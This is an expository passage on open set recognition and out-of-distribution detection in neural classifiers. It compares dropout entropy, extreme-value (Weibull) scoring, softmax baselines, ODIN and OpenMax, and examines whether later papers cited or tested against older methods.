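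Bayesian methods treat disagreement among many possible settings of a network's weights as uncertainty. This approach helps only if the settings disagree about unfamiliar inputs, and closed-world training does not ensure that they will. Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that takes less computation, runs the same image through the network many times, switches off a random selection of units on each pass and averages the softmax scores. Suppose half the passes give three classes scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the other half give 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The entropy of a single pass is 0.11, but the entropy of the average is 0.74 because the passes disagree. If every pass gives an owl a score of 0.98 for "T-shirt" and 0.01 for each of the other two classes, the entropy of the average stays at 0.11.

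In 2019 Mundt and colleagues tested networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, using 50 dropout passes per image. The repeated passes separated known from unknown images much better than a single pass did, but the networks still made confident predictions for many unknown images.

### Extreme values on a variational network

Their alternative applies extreme value theory to a different kind of network. They had developed the approach earlier that year for continual learning, in *Unified Probabilistic Deep Continual Learning through Generative Replay and Open Set Recognition* (2019). A variational network turns each image x into a probability distribution over vectors z, here with 60 numbers each, and classifies the image from z. One version also has a decoder that reconstructs the image from z. Training maximises

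E[log p(x|z) + log p(y|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards correct classification. The third term, weighted by β, keeps the distribution q(z|x) for each image close to a simple standard distribution p(z). The version without a decoder omits the first term.

The detector then applies the calibration stage of OpenMax to these vectors, fitting each class's Weibull distribution to the largest 5% of the distances. The 2019 algorithm, as printed, rejects an image if it is an outlier for any class, so it would reject an ordinary T-shirt that is far from the shoe classes. The 2020 paper gives the sensible rule, which rejects an image only if it is an outlier for every class.

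The table shows the share of unknown images that each network rejected when the threshold kept 95% of the clothing images.

| Network trained on Fashion-MNIST | Digits, entropy | Digits, Weibull | CIFAR-100, entropy | CIFAR-100, Weibull | House numbers, entropy | House numbers, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38% | 63% | 25% | 40% | 18% | 31% |
| Variational, no decoder | 51% | 67% | 45% | 48% | 29% | 32% |
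| Variational, with decoder | 55% | 91% | 53% | 93% | 39% | 89% |
| No decoder, 50 dropout passes | 92% | 95% | 72% | 77% | 48% | 59% |
| With decoder, 50 dropout passes | 84% | 95% | 68% | 98% | 50% | 95% |

Uncertainty was more useful than the lesson suggests. Without a decoder, dropout raised the share of digits rejected by entropy from 51% to 92%. But even with dropout, entropy missed about half of the house-number images.

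Remembering to apply the older statistical method, extreme value theory, to an ordinary classifier would not have been enough either. On the standard network, the Weibull score rejected only 31% of the house numbers. Adding the decoder to the variational network raised its rejection rate from 32% to 89%, probably because z then had to retain details that a classifier could discard.

The results reported by Mundt and colleagues include exceptions to their statement that the extreme value approach did better than entropy in all cases. For the standard network trained on handwritten digits, entropy rejected more images than the Weibull score on four of the six unknown datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, entropy rejected 91.1% of images and the Weibull score rejected 87.6%.

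The unknown images all came from separate datasets, so a detector could reject them for their style. Some belonged to known classes. The researchers trained one network on house numbers and tested it on handwritten digits, though both datasets contain the digits 0 to 9. With the decoder and 50 dropout passes, the network rejected every handwritten digit under both scores. This is perfect out-of-distribution detection, but in open set recognition every one of those rejections is an error, because the digits belong to known classes.

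#### A test with damaged images

In their 2020 paper, Mundt and colleagues test the lesson about uncertainty in active learning. A network started with 100 labelled CIFAR-10 images, and a selection method repeatedly chose 100 more for labelling. In one version, they first corrupted 7.5% of the images with noise, blur, artificial weather and similar effects. The table shows accuracy with 2,900 labelled images, averaged over five runs.

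| Selection method | Clean images | Some corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| Highest entropy, with dropout | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| Extreme value method | 57.4% | 56.8% |

Choosing the most uncertain images became worse than choosing at random, because the most uncertain images were often the damaged ones. The extreme value method chose unusual images but skipped those with an outlier probability above 0.95. These results support the claim that uncertainty is a poor guide to which images are worth labelling, but they are weaker evidence about unknown classes, since every image still belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

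### What later papers cited

"Forgotten" could mean that later researchers did not cite the older work, stopped comparing their own methods with it, or ignored its lessons when they designed tests. A handful of papers cannot show how the whole field behaved, but they do show that these three things did not always happen together.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which introduced the softmax baseline, is the clearest case of missing citations. None of its 41 references is by Chow, Scheirer, Bendale or Boult. Yet one of its two problems, predicting when a classifier is wrong, is the one Chow studied in 1957, and the other, detecting out-of-distribution examples, overlaps with open set recognition. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited some older research from a different tradition, including a 1997 paper on confidence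 in speech recognition.

"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" (2016) omits earlier work on open set recognition, and may therefore have proposed as future work an idea that had already been tried. It suggests that an input may be out-of-distribution if it lies abnormally far from other examples of its predicted class. Li and Wechsler had used distances of this kind to reject strangers' faces in 2005, and OpenMax had used the distance to a class's mean logits in 2015.

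Salehi and colleagues describe open set work on modifying softmax as concurrent with the baseline paper. This timing may excuse the missing reference to OpenMax, but the formal definition of open set recognition had been published three years earlier.

Researchers who called their subject open set recognition continued to cite its early work. *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (2020) cites the 2014 paper that introduced compact abating probability. *Recognition Awareness* (2021) describes the 2013 definition and the 1-vs-Set machine. *Dynamic Against Dynamic* (2024) cites the 2013 definition alongside Vaze and colleagues' study of ordinary classifiers. Surveys from 2021 on anomaly detection, out-of-distribution detection and reject options also connect these fields. Papers on open set recognition would be expected to cite the subject's early work, so their citations are little evidence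 of whether researchers outside it remembered that work.

### Which methods stayed in the comparisons

Hendrycks and Gimpel compared the softmax score only with that of their own module, which reconstructs the input and learns to tell clean training examples from deliberately distorted ones. The module raised average AUROC from 0.93 to 1.00 for handwritten digits and from 0.80 to 0.97 for speech. They did not compare either score with a density model, a one-class SVM or an extreme value detector.

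The next well-known detector in this line was ODIN, which adjusts the softmax scores and makes small changes to the input. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) presents ODIN as a large improvement on the state of the art, meaning the softmax baseline. The baseline's inventors had offered it as a starting point no more than a year earlier.

OpenMax, by contrast, remained in open set comparisons. Neal and colleagues included it in 2018, and BC and colleagues did so in 2026 for cattle identification. The 2018 figures given earlier do not include the older SVM methods or the Extreme Value Machine (EVM).

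One possible reason is that the older methods had been performing worse than the alternatives. The cattle study supports this for OpenMax, which did worse there than plain cosine similarity. But the study tested only one kind of task, with a few photographs of each of many animals, and OpenMax could compare better on other data.

The benchmark figures from 2018 are less conclusive, since OpenMax did slightly better than softmax on some datasets and slightly worse on others. Vaze and colleagues later applied better training to ordinary classifiers, the counterfactual method and ARPL, but not to OpenMax. Much of softmax's apparent weakness came from short training, so some of OpenMax's may have too.

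The EVM did well in the early tests on AlexNet and face features, although the conditions probably favoured it in both. Neither test used features from a current pretrained model, so neither shows whether the EVM would still be competitive. Researchers may also have avoided it for practical reasons, such as its memory use and sensitivity to tail size.

#### Old ideas in new detectors

Some older ideas returned in newer algorithms. Mundt and colleagues describe the Mahalanobis score as "strongly related" to OpenMax. Both measure an input's distance from the average of a known class. Nearest-neighbour scores also revive an approach that Li and Wechsler had used for faces.

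Training on background data also has an older version, which Mundt and colleagues identify as "inference with the universum". It gives a learning algorithm examples that belong to none of the classes. Outlier exposure does something similar with deep networks and far more images. Mundt and colleagues object that no set of such examples can cover every unknown input, but they accept that one may be enough where the environment naturally limits what can appear.

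That objection also applies to their own method, because an unknown class whose images produce vectors close to those of T-shirts will still pass. No detector trained only on known classes can rule this out, so being unable to cover every unknown class is no reason to prefer extreme value theory to background data. The choice has to depend on how well each method works on realistic unknown classes.

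### Whether the tests ignored older lessons

Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that networks are overconfident. They open their paper with the problem and report that a digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. They also show that confidence could still separate digits from that noise, with an AUROC of 0.90, because most digits received even higher confidence. Unknown inputs can score high and still be detected, as long as known inputs usually score higher.

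In their text experiments, they also held out some topics from training and treated documents on those topics as unknown.

| Collection | Known topics | Unknown topics | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Reuters 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Reuters 52 | 40 | 12 | 0.95 |

These are open set tests, although they were not called that, and they avoid the weakness of taking unknown inputs from a second dataset. The image tests have this weakness because their unknown inputs were noise or pictures from other collections. One of them used photographs of scenes as the unknown inputs for a CIFAR-10 classifier and gave an AUROC of 0.95.

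Later work did drop the older practice of measuring performance at a chosen threshold. Scheirer and colleagues had done this, and face recognition researchers report detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel preferred AUROC partly because it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

The complaint about test design applies most strongly to continual learning, the field in which Mundt and colleagues made it. The benchmarks they describe divide MNIST, CIFAR or ImageNet into groups of classes and introduce the groups one after another. These tests measure how much the network forgets, but they usually include no inputs from classes outside the sequence, so a network can do well even if it would confidently mislabel every such input. Mundt and colleagues acknowledge a few exceptions, including their own earlier work.

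### Two names for overlapping problems

Salehi and colleagues credit Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the name "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate such detectors for deep networks. They add that earlier work on anomalies had often used poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper introduced the name along with public datasets, standard measures and a baseline that anyone could run on a trained classifier, so others could easily build on it without consulting the open set literature.

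The broader name was useful because "open set recognition" would not have described all of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests. In one, they took a system that labels words in newspaper text as nouns, verbs and so on, and checked whether its confidence could distinguish newspaper text from weblogs. The AUROC was only 0.61. Weblogs contain the same parts of speech as newspapers, so this is a change of style with no unknown class.

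"Out-of-distribution detection" and "open set recognition" describe the same task in tests that hold out classes, but having two names made relevant work harder to find. A researcher who searched only for the first term would find softmax and ODIN as the methods to beat, while one who searched only for the second would find OpenMax. Other differences in vocabulary made searching harder still. *Recognition Awareness*, for instance, calls known classes "domestic" and unknown ones "foreign".

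Research on open set recognition and research on out-of-distribution detection never separated completely. *Opening Deep Neural Networks with Generative Models* (2021) cites the 2013 definition and OpenMax from the first field, and the softmax baseline and ODIN from the second. The title of Mundt and colleagues' 2019 paper uses both names for a single set of experiments, even though some of the images their detectors were supposed to reject showed digits the network had learned to recognise.
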